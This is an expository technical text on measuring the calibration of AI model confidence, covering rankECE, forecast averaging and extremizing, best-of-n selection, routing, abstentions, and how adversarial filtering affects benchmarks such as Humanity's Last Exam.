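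On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is close to the true value if the gap doesn't swing up and down too often along the scale. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four pretrained language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They treated a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the truth and compared it with estimates from samples of 100 to 10,000. For all four models, rankECE was closer to the truth overall than binned estimates. With one bin for every 20 reviews, the binned estimates stayed too high even in large samples. Ten bins worked well for two models but not the other two.

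However, a single rankECE estimate can be unreliable even though the estimator is unbiased on average. For 1,000 calibrated answers near 0.8, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives rankECE a standard deviation of about 0.005, the square of a 7-point gap. A model that is overconfident by 5 points everywhere would raise rankECE by only half a standard deviation. In the same case, the debiased estimator with ten bins has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 because it averages the 100 answers in each bin before squaring. rankECE is better suited to large samples and to errors that change quickly with confidence. Its basic definition also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, so evaluators need Chatterjee and Barber's extended version for models that state round numbers.

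The choice of measure matters less when miscalibration is large. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested an image classifier on 40,000 images and found a calibration error of 0.094 whether they used equal-width bins, adaptive bins or kernel smoothing. After they recalibrated the classifier with temperature scaling, a common method that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, the errors were 0.026, 0.055 and 0.026, respectively.

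Chidambaram and Ge then replaced every confidence with a single number, the classifier's accuracy on other images. All three measures fell to 0.002, even though the confidences no longer contained any information about which answers were right. The Brier score rose from 0.227 to 0.275. They advise researchers to report a score of this kind alongside any measure of calibration error.

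## Averaging several forecasts of one question

Developers of AI forecasting systems often ask several models the same question, or one model several times, and report the mean forecast. Unlike pooling, averaging produces new forecasts, which are usually too cautious even if every original forecast came from a calibrated model.

### Two calibrated models and their average

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two models forecast it from different evidence. Each model gives either 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. Among cases with the same outcome, one model's forecast carries no information about the other's.

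The event happens in 500 of 1,000 questions. Each model gives 0.8 in 80% of these cases, so both do in 64% of them, or 320. In the other 500, each model gives 0.8 20% of the time, so both do in 4%, or 20. Both models therefore give 0.8 on 340 questions, and the event happens in 320 of them, or 94%.

| Forecasts | Average | Questions | Event happens | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 94% |
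| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 0.5 | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 6% |

Each model is perfectly calibrated on its own. The first model gives 0.8 on 500 questions, and the event happens in 400 of them: 320 of the 340 where the second model agrees and 80 of the 160 where it doesn't. The averaged forecast is off by 14 points at both ends, and its ECE is 0.096. Its mean equals the overall frequency of the event, 0.5, so the overall gap is zero.

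The average is too close to 0.5 because the second 0.8 reflects new evidence, which averaging ignores. Either model's evidence alone raises the odds of the event from 1:1 to 4:1. Together they raise the odds to 16:1, a probability of 94%, but the average is still 0.8. If both models had used the same evidence, they would always agree and 0.8 would be correct. If they used the same evidence on a random half of the questions and independent evidence on the rest, the event would happen 86% of the time when both gave 0.8.

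*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) splits each of two forecasts of a quantity into a part that both forecasters know and a part that only one knows. An equal average counts the shared part in full but each private part at half its value.

The 14-point gap is genuine miscalibration in the average forecast, so anyone who acts on an average of 0.8 should treat it as 0.94. For the two models, the gap is an artifact of averaging, because both are calibrated on these same questions. An evaluator who plots only the average and reports that the models are underconfident is wrongly attributing the average's underconfidence to them.

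### The theorem and its conditions

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that the average of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated in general. The theorem has three conditions:

- every member of the average is calibrated;
- the weights add up to 1 and don't depend on the forecasts;
- at least two members with positive weight sometimes give different forecasts.

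Satopää extends the result to any numerical outcome and shows the direction of the error. The averaged forecast has the right overall mean but varies less than its recalibrated version, so it is too close to the base rate (how often the event happens overall). This holds on average over all forecasts, so individual points on the curve can still be correct, like the one at 0.5 in the example, or err in the other direction.

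For two forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the proof needs only the Brier score. A forecast of p implies an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). If a forecaster is calibrated, the implied and actual scores are equal on average. Now let m be the mean of two forecasts p₁ and p₂, and let D = (p₁ − p₂)² ÷ 4 measure their disagreement. By simple algebra,

actual score of m = average actual score of the members − D,

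implied score of m = average implied score of the members + D.

The members' actual and implied scores are equal on average, so the mean forecast scores better than its own probabilities imply by 2D, where D measures how much the members disagree. A calibrated forecaster would show no such difference, so the mean can be calibrated only if the members never disagree.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves this relation for a large family of scores and any number of forecasts. The underconfidence is always twice the expected disagreement. His proof requires only that each member's implied and actual scores match on average, which is a weaker condition than full calibration.

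In the two-model example, D is 0.09 when the models disagree and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 0.029. Each model scores 0.160, as its forecasts imply. The averaged forecasts imply a score of 0.189 but achieve 0.131, and the difference of 0.058 is twice the mean of D. The disagreement that makes the averaged forecasts underconfident also makes them more accurate than either model. Replacing the averaged forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.94 and 0.06 would lower the score further, to 0.118.

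The same problem affects forecasts of quantities such as inflation, where each forecaster gives a whole distribution. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, credit Stephen Hora with first proving, in 2004, that a weighted average of calibrated distributions is not calibrated. The variance of the averaged distribution is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means. If two forecasters expect inflation of 2% and 4%, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the averaged distribution has a standard deviation of 1.41 points, so its ranges will usually be too wide.

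The theorem doesn't cover medians and trimmed means, because the values of the forecasts determine which of them are used. Satopää proves a weaker result for these methods. If forecasters have finite information, any combination that always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecast when they disagree must lose or distort some of that information. Such a combination could still be calibrated, but it would then be less informative than a combination of those forecasts could be.

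### A calibrated average can hide overconfident members

Suppose the two models see the same evidence as before but forecast 0.94 instead of 0.8 and 0.06 instead of 0.2. The event still happens 80% of the time when a given model forecasts 0.94, so each model is overconfident by 14 points. But their average is now perfectly calibrated. When both forecast 0.94, the event happens 94% of the time, and when they disagree, their average is 0.5 and the event happens half the time.

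By the theorem, if an average with fixed weights is calibrated and its members sometimes disagree, at least one member must be miscalibrated. A good calibration curve for an average therefore doesn't show that its members are calibrated.

Averaging can also help when members differ by chance rather than because they have different evidence. For example, the evidence might justify a forecast of 0.7 on every question, while a model gives 0.6 or 0.8 at random. The event happens 70% of the time in both cases, so the single forecasts are off by 10 points in opposite directions, but the mean of many runs is close to the correct 0.7. Satopää gives the classic example of a 1906 country fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. They had all looked at the same animal, and their mean guess of 1,197 pounds was one pound too low.

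Machine learning researchers long believed that averaging the predictions of neural networks improves calibration, because the networks they averaged were usually overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2021) tested this belief on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the paper averaged the same networks twice, once as trained and once after recalibrating each network separately. On 1,000 images from Imagenette, which has ten classes, it averaged 30 networks trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images and tends to make networks underconfident. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

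| Networks | Single network | Average | Average, then recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, as trained (overconfident) | 9.8 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, each recalibrated first | 2.1 | 13.2 | – |
| Imagenette, trained with mixup | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.5 |

The two CIFAR-100 rows are the clearest evidence because they use the same networks and images. Averaging reduced the error by 40% when the networks were overconfident and multiplied it by six when they were nearly calibrated.

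A classifier's confidence is the probability of its top class. Averaging several classifiers' forecasts usually raises accuracy, but the average's confidence can't exceed the members' mean confidence, and it is lower whenever the members have different top classes. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised accuracy from 70.8% to 78.4%. If the average of the recalibrated networks was underconfident throughout, its ECE of 13.2 points means its mean confidence was only about 65%.

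Averaging just a few networks can cause most of the increase in calibration error. On 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, Rahaman and Thiery measured an ECE of 7.3 points for one network, 12.4 for an average of four and 13.9 for an average of 15. The Brier score improved as networks were added, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy or the Brier score would have missed the rise in ECE.

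### Correcting the average

The correction has to come after the averaging. The average was underconfident when Rahaman and Thiery recalibrated each network first. When they chose one correction for all the networks to make the average score well, the individual networks became slightly overconfident, as in the example with 0.94 and 0.06.

Forecasters often correct an average by extremizing it, or moving it away from 0.5. One common method averages the log odds of the forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor d:

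log odds of the combined forecast = d × mean log odds of the members.

In the two-model example, d = 2 gives exactly the right answer. Two forecasts of 0.8 have odds of 4:1, and doubling the log odds squares the odds to 16:1, or 94%. When the models disagree, their log odds cancel and the combined forecast stays at 0.5. For k calibrated models and a base rate of 50%, the right factor is k if their evidence is independent and 1 if they all have the same evidence. The best factor for real forecasters is usually between the two, and it also changes if the forecasters are themselves miscalibrated.

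Extremizing away from 0.5 can move a forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from 50%. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and two calibrated models both give 0.3 from independent evidence. Each model's evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of 3.86. Both together raise them to 1.65:1, so the event happens 62% of the time. The average of 0.3 is too low, yet extremizing it with d = 2 lowers it to 0.16. The average should move away from the base rate, which here means upwards.

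Ranjan and Gneiting propose a more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool. It passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. Setting both parameters to 3 turns 0.8 into 0.94, leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.2 into 0.06, which almost exactly corrects the two-model average. Unequal parameters allow for a base rate other than 50%. In *Combining predictive distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) apply the method to whole distributions, including forecasts of stock returns and daily temperatures.

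Evaluators normally have to estimate the correction's parameters from past questions with known outcomes. A fixed correction can also become outdated, because an average's miscalibration changes when its members or their weights change. Wu and Griffin therefore update the correction as new outcomes arrive. They find that the updated correction improves accuracy most clearly when the original average was badly calibrated, and there is little to gain when it was already close to calibrated.

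### Averages of language-model forecasts

Extremizing, which moves the average forecast away from 0.5, has a good record with human forecasters but mixed results with language models. Satopää reports that it substantially improved the average's accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts of world events.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that runs a language model with web search ten times on each question. A single run had a Brier score of 0.120, and the mean of ten runs scored 0.114. Multiplying the log odds of the mean by √3, a factor taken from earlier theoretical work, lowered the score to 0.108. This factor turns 0.8 into 0.92. We would expect this improvement if the runs had found different evidence and averaging had diluted it, but the developers attribute it to the model's own tendency to give forecasts too close to 0.5. A better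 Brier score after extremizing doesn't show which explanation is right, because either effect would make the average too cautious.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same extremizing factor to forecasts from a GPT-5.1 system with web search, and the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154. Averaging ten runs without extremizing improved it to 0.142. The test shows that a factor that works for one system can be wrong for another. It doesn't show whether the ten-run mean was underconfident, because they applied the factor to the system's original forecasts rather than to that mean.

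Repeated samples from one model without new evidence should behave more like the guesses about the ox, except that the samples can all share the same error. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, averaging hardly changed calibration. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compares it with Platt scaling, which fits a factor and a constant for the log odds to past outcomes:

| Model | Single forecast, ECE | Average of samples, ECE | Platt scaling, ECE |
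|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (3 samples) | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (10 samples) | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

Averaging removes only the errors that vary between samples. Most of the miscalibration remained, so it was probably common to all the samples. Platt scaling, which used the outcomes, could correct it.

Different models are more likely to have different evidence or to interpret it differently. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, combined 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters on questions from ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions about real events. The simple mean matched or beat both members' Brier scores in 66% of pairs, but matched or beat both members' ECEs in only 42%. When they instead learned the weights from other questions and did not require them to add up to 1, the ECE figure rose to 63%.

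The learned weights suggest that the models' own errors mattered more than the dilution of evidence. Peng and colleagues also combined log odds, where weights that sum to more than 1 would extremize the forecasts. Across nine groups of models, each with at least 4,000 shared questions, the weights for the most accurate pair in each group summed to between 0.65 and 0.85. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, these weights turn two forecasts of 0.9 into 0.83. The best weights for calibrated models would have made the combined forecasts more extreme, so the fact that these weights made them more cautious points to overconfident models.

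## Choosing answers by their confidence

Developers and evaluators often use confidence to choose which answers to count. A company may act only on answers above 90% confidence, or ask a model for 32 answers to the same question and use the one with the highest confidence. If a model is calibrated, the answers that pass a threshold on its own confidence are calibrated too. But the highest of several calibrated forecasts is often miscalibrated, because the rejected forecasts can also contain information about the outcome.

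### Thresholds leave the curve in place

As the first section explained, selecting answers by a model's own confidence has a retention ratio of 1, so a threshold removes points from the curve but doesn't move the ones that remain. Suppose a calibrated model gives 400 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 240 are right, and 600 with confidence 0.9, of which 540 are right. If a company acts only on answers above 0.7, the mean confidence and accuracy of the answers it uses both rise from 78% to 90%.

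A threshold does change the mix of confidences, which matters if the model is miscalibrated. If the model had been right on only 160 of the 400 answers with confidence 0.6, its ECE would be 0.08 over all answers but 0 over those above the threshold, which are the ones the company uses. A threshold also shrinks the sample, which raises the noise floor. If evaluators choose a threshold because it gives a low error rate, and report the error rate from the same data, that rate will tend to be too low.

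*PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark for routing decisions, reports a typical gain in accuracy from keeping only the most confident answers. One model got 77.3% of all items right, and 83.3% of the 80% on which it was most confident, so it got only about 53% of the remaining fifth right. The model was still overconfident on the items kept, because its mean confidence on them must have been at least 84.7%, its mean over all items.

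A well-calibrated model may still have few answers that pass a strict threshold. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) built models that choose between given options and assign a probability to each. On 2,986 held-out examples, the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters had calibration errors of 3.7, 2.2 and 1.6 percentage points. When at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, about half of the answers from each of the two larger models could be accepted, but only 2% from the smallest, because it made too many errors at high confidence.

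### The higher of two calibrated forecasts

The two calibrated models from the previous section each forecast 0.8 or 0.2, using different evidence. Suppose a forecaster always reports the higher of their two forecasts:

| Higher forecast | Questions | Event happens | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 660 | 480 | 73% | +0.07 |
| 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 6% | +0.14 |

The higher forecast is 0.8 whenever at least one model gives 0.8. This includes the 320 questions where the models disagree, on which the event happens only half the time. The higher forecast is 0.2 only when both models give 0.2, so, like the average, it doesn't reflect the second piece of evidence.

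The size of the overall gap follows from simple algebra. The higher of two numbers equals their mean plus half the difference between them. If both forecasters are calibrated, each one's mean forecast equals the base rate, so

mean of the higher forecast − base rate = ½ × mean of |p₁ − p₂|.

Here the models differ by 0.6 on 32% of questions, which gives a gap of 0.096. Two calibrated forecasters of the same event avoid this error only if they always agree.

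*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. It falls to 0.54 if neighbouring options are 1 standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007).

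Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for the case where one judge scores n items. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the judge overestimates the winner by

(standard deviation of the errors) × √(1 − λ) × mₙ,

where λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real quality, and mₙ is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. This maximum is 0.85 for three items and about 2.07 for 32. More candidates therefore make the overestimate larger, and more reliable scores make it smaller.

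Estimates are unbiased if, for example, options worth 0 get an average estimate of 0, and calibrated if options estimated at 0.8 are worth 0.8 on average. Accepting only options whose estimates pass a threshold leaves calibrated estimates accurate on average, but it can make unbiased ones too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change makes a system worse by 1 point, and developers measure its effect with a standard error of 1 point. If they accept the change only when the measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements overstate the true effect by about 1.53 points on average, even though the change isn't competing with any other candidate. A calibrated estimate would already account for how often harmful changes look good.

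Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. For two forecasts of the same event, the adjustment has to combine the evidence behind both, as doubling the mean log odds did in the two-model example.

Selection is harmless if the rejected forecasts add no information beyond the chosen one. Zhuang and colleagues prove a version of this condition. Let q be the confidence of an answer and T everything else that determines whether the system returns it. If

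P(right | q, T) = q,

the returned answers are calibrated. The two-model example violates the condition, because a forecast of 0.8 means 94% or 50% depending on the other forecast. Unrelated questions satisfy it. If someone asks a calibrated model 100 unrelated questions and acts only on the most confident answer, the other 99 confidences reveal nothing about whether that answer is right.

### Best-of-n sampling

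In best-of-n sampling, developers generate n answers to the same question and use the one with the highest score. The score often comes from a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that an answer is right. The scores of the rejected answers can indicate how hard the question is.

Suppose there are 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard questions, and a verifier gives each answer a score of 0.8 or 0.3. It gives 0.8 to three quarters of the answers to easy questions, and 90% of these are right. It gives 0.8 to one quarter of the answers to hard questions, and 50% of these are right. With one answer per question, 750 + 250 answers score 0.8 and 675 + 125 of them are right, so the verifier is calibrated at 0.8. With more answers per question, more of the hard questions produce at least one answer that scores 0.8:

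| Answers per question | Easy questions with a top score of 0.8 | Hard questions with a top score of 0.8 | Accuracy of selected answers at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 250 | 80% |
| 2 | 938 | 438 | 77% |
| 4 | 996 | 684 | 74% |
| 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 70% |

The verifier scores every answer as before, but as n grows, more of the selected answers come from hard questions, where a score of 0.8 is less reliable. If answers scored 0.8 were correct 80% of the time on both easy and hard questions, their accuracy would stay at 80% for any n.

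Zhuang and colleagues measured the same effect with real models. When their 9-billion-parameter verifier gave a single answer 80–90% confidence, the answer was right 92% of the time. When the verifier picked the best of 32 answers, its picks in that confidence range were right only 78% of the time. Calibrating the verifiers on single answers first did not prevent this. With 16 answers per question, confidence in the selected answers was too high for 111 of 113 generator–verifier pairs, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of answers in all 126 runs.

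They also checked whether the scores of competing answers helped predict if an answer was correct. They took answers with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 and split them into three groups by the average score of the other answers to the same question. Accuracy was 75.6% in the group with the lowest averages, 93.4% in the middle group and 98.3% in the highest. The other answers' scores clearly provided information about an answer's correctness beyond its own score.

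The gap between confidence and accuracy is genuine miscalibration of the best-of-32 system, so its users should not trust the winning score. The gap is an artifact if an evaluator treats it as evidence that the verifier is overconfident about single answers. Developers can make the opposite mistake by testing a verifier on single answers and then using it for selection. Zhuang and colleagues chose confidence thresholds on single answers to keep the error rate below 5%, but the best-of-16 answers exceeded that rate for 44 of 67 pairs. No pair exceeded it when they chose the thresholds on selected answers.

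They corrected the confidence of selected answers with a formula that uses the winning score, the average score of all candidates and n. In tests with five verifiers, overconfidence ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 points before the correction, and afterward the gap was at most 1.2 points in either direction. But the correction depends on the questions. Across their experiments, corrections fitted on one set of questions left up to 6.1 points of overconfidence on new datasets.

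Even when selection leaves confidence calibrated, it may not find better answers. In an example from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model gives two answers to one question, one of them right, with confidence 1/2 in each. It gives three answers to another question, one of them right, with confidence 1/3 in each. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, both across all the answers and across those picked by confidence, but picking this way is no better than picking at random. Confidence is useful for best-of-n sampling only if it differs between right and wrong answers to the same question.

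Experiments with language models suggest that choosing answers by their confidence often helps little. *SCATR* (2026) finds that picking answers by measures based on token probabilities often works little better than picking at random. In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 128 answers per question and compared the most confident answer with the most frequent one. Over five benchmarks, the most confident answer was right 73.4% of the time for DeepSeek-R1-8B and the most frequent one 73.1%. For Qwen3-32B, each was right 73.9% of the time. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, choosing by confidence was 3 percentage points less accurate than choosing by frequency for both models. Their confidence score is an average of log probabilities, not a probability, so the experiment can't show whether the chosen answers were overconfident.

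Training for calibration doesn't necessarily improve the ranking of answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained a model to state calibrated confidence and reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Using answer probabilities as confidence gave an ECE of 0.36. Yet answer probabilities were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated confidence. These comparisons are mostly between answers to different questions, so they don't show which measure would be better for choosing among answers to the same question.

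### Routing between models

To save money, developers may let a small model answer the questions on which its confidence is high and send the rest to a larger model. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such a system on 4,828 mathematics questions. It set the confidence threshold to limit how often the small model answered wrongly when the larger one would have been right. Overall accuracy was between 82.4% and 82.8%, compared with 82.6% when the larger model answered every question.

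The threshold depends only on the small model's own confidence, so it doesn't make that model look miscalibrated, but it can make the larger model look miscalibrated. Suppose the larger model gives 0.8 confidence on 500 easy questions, of which it gets 450 right, and on 500 hard ones, of which it gets 350 right. It is calibrated over all 1,000. If the small model sends it only the hard questions, the larger model will be right on 70% of them while giving 0.8 confidence.

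Zhuang and colleagues found this pattern in several systems. Some of their models answer immediately if they are confident and otherwise reason at length first. Under such a rule, 11 of 12 models gave final answers after reasoning that were less accurate than other answers of equal confidence. When a small model passed its least certain 30% of questions to a larger one, the larger model was overconfident on them by 2.3 to 8.4 points. The effect can also go the other way, because reasoning sometimes helps a lot on problems where initial confidence is low.

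Other systems ask several models and use the most confident one's answer. This differs from taking the higher forecast of an event, because each model states its confidence in its own answer. In the two-model example, a forecast of 0.2 is an 80% confident "no". Both models are always 80% confident, so the system picks between them at random and is right 80% of the time. When confidence varies, the curse can return. If two models answer the easy and hard questions above, and their confidence follows the same pattern as the verifier's scores, the answers selected with a confidence of 0.8 will be right 77% of the time.

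A rejected answer's confidence is especially informative when that answer contradicts the chosen one. If one model gives 0.8 to an answer and another gives 0.7 to a different answer, and only one of the answers can be right, the two probabilities can't both be correct given all the evidence, because they sum to more than 1. The router should then lower its confidence in the answer it chose. When both models give the same answer, the router should often raise its confidence.

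*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined groups of model agents in which the most confident agent gives the group's answer. In two tests with Gemma models, this rule was 5.6 and 11.2 points less accurate than choosing a valid answer at random. In the main test, with gpt-oss on mathematics problems, recalibration cut ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, but the routing rules all performed within 1.1 points of each other. Recalibration can make confidence scores more accurate without improving the choice of answer. If it applies the same increasing function to every agent's confidence, the same agent is still chosen.

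### The most probable of several options

A classifier that gives each option a probability and picks the most probable one is also choosing the highest of several forecasts. Whether that highest probability is calibrated depends on what "calibrated" means for the full set of options.

One definition looks at each option separately. Whenever the classifier gives option A a probability of 0.4, A must be right 40% of the time, and likewise for every other option and value. This isn't enough to make the top choice calibrated. The following example comes from Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, and has ten cases in each row:

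| Probabilities of A, B, C | Cases where A, B, C is right | Top choice | Top choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 | A at 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 | C at 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 | B at 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 | B at 0.6 | 7 |

The classifier gives A a probability of 0.4 in the first and third rows, and A is right in 8 of those 20 cases, or 40%. All the other probabilities also match how often their options are right. But A is the top choice only in the first row, where it is right 30% of the time. In the second row, the top choice is C, also at 0.4. Across these two rows, the top choice is right in 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. The classifier is therefore calibrated for each option but overconfident by 5 percentage points in its top choice.

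A stricter definition requires the whole list of probabilities to be correct at once. Among all cases with the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the three options must be right 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) show in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* that a model calibrated in this sense is also calibrated on its top choice. All cases with the same list have the same top choice, which is right as often as its probability indicates. Averaging over different lists with the same top probability doesn't change this. Choosing the most probable option causes no optimizer's curse, because the definition already takes the rejected options' probabilities into account.

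The reverse is not true. In another of their examples, a classifier gives two equally common lists, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), and the true frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The top choice always has a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time on average, but the probabilities for every option are wrong. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) therefore requires confidence to be correct for each predicted label separately.

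If evaluators ask a language model about each option in a separate yes-or-no question, the probabilities may not add up to 1. Zhuang and colleagues found that the sum was off by 0.25 on average for their smallest single-pass model and by 0.04 for their largest. Michael and colleagues asked for the probabilities of all options together and rescaled them when they didn't add up to 1, but rescaling doesn't make the probabilities calibrated.

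### Abstentions and missing answers

A model may decline to answer, exceed its length limit or reply in a format that the evaluator's software can't read. If evaluators score each model only on the questions it answered, they compare the models on different questions.

Suppose two models give 0.7 confidence on each of 1,000 questions, and both would get 450 of 500 easy ones and 250 of 500 hard ones right, so both are calibrated. But the second model writes longer replies and runs out of space on every hard question. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 90%, so it looks underconfident by 20 points and much more capable than the first model. If a model instead abstains whenever its confidence is low, its remaining answers stay calibrated, but their accuracy still can't be compared with that of a model that answers everything.

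Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which all 11 models gave a usable answer, so every model was evaluated on the same set. This left 995 of 1,000 science questions, 2,503 of 3,270 true-or-false questions, and 86 of 230 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Under this rule, even a small failure rate per model can remove most of the questions. If each model had failed on a random 8.6% of the puzzles, independently of the others, only 37% of the puzzles would have remained, which matches the actual share.

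Under the rule, one model's failure also removes the other models' answers to that puzzle, which can distort their curves. If each model failed independently on 8.6% of puzzles, a dropped puzzle would still have usable answers from nine or ten models on average. Reporting each model's results on all its usable answers, alongside those on the shared puzzles, would help reveal such a distortion.

Evaluators can also calculate how much the missing replies could change the results. If a model answers 91.4% of questions and gets 60% of those right, its accuracy on the full set is between 55%, if all the missing answers were wrong, and 63%, if all were right. Calibration is harder to bound because a missing reply usually has no confidence value.

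Counting every missing reply as wrong keeps the set of questions the same but can penalise a model for a technical fault. In one test by Zhuang and colleagues, incomplete replies lowered a model's benchmark score from 66.36 to 61.31. They now accept a run only if at least 99.9% of requests are completed.

Deliberate abstentions need a different treatment, because a model that abstains when it would probably be wrong is useful. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) finds that longer reasoning improves selective question answering, and recommends reporting results under both "Exam Odds" and "Jeopardy Odds". Exam Odds have no penalty for wrong answers, so a model has no reason to abstain. Under Jeopardy Odds, a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another answers 60 and gets 54 right. The first model wins by 70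 to 54 under Exam Odds, but the second wins by 48 to 40 if each wrong answer loses a point. Under Jeopardy Odds, a calibrated model should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.5.

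## Benchmarks built from questions that models fail

Benchmark designers often test candidate questions on existing models and keep only the ones the models get wrong, a practice called adversarial filtering. This keeps a benchmark hard, but it also removes right answers more often than wrong ones, which can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident.

### How the filter changes accuracy

Suppose a calibrated model gives 0.8 confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The designers keep only the questions that a second model, the filter, gets wrong. Similar questions are hard for both models, so the filter solves 90% of the 800 questions that the first model got right but only half of the 200 that the first model got wrong. That leaves 80 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The retention ratio is 0.1 (the share of right answers kept) divided by 0.5 (the share of wrong answers kept),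 or 1/5. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 44%, while its confidence stays at 0.8.

The whole effect comes from shared errors. If the filter had solved 90% of the questions in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and accuracy would still be 80%. A second filter with the same solving rates, whose errors are independent of the first filter's within each group, would leave 1% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, lowering accuracy to 14%. Real filters also share errors with each other, so each extra filter usually lowers accuracy less than an independent one would.

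The effect is strongest when the model under test was also used to filter the questions. If it always gave the same answers, it would score 0% on the questions that remain, however good it was on the full set. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so it will get some of these questions right on a second attempt. Its score is the share of its earlier failures that it corrects.

### Humanity's Last Exam

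The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organizers tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions passed. Human reviewers then refined these and chose the final set.

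The evaluators ask each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence. It is instructed to record 100 if it finds no confidence. A model whose confidence averages 40% when it states one, but which leaves it out of a tenth of its replies, would appear to average 46%.

HLE reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them:

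RMS error = √[Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × (accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin)²].

For the ten-answer example in the first section, the RMS error is 0.255 and the ECE is 0.25. The RMS error is never smaller than the ECE with the same bins. In the first published results, eight models had accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4% and calibration errors between 73 and 89 percentage points.

### Scale's analysis of o3

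In April 2025, OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini had much lower calibration errors on HLE than their predecessors. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models were really better calibrated. It compared each model with a baseline that kept the model's answers but replaced every confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
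|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

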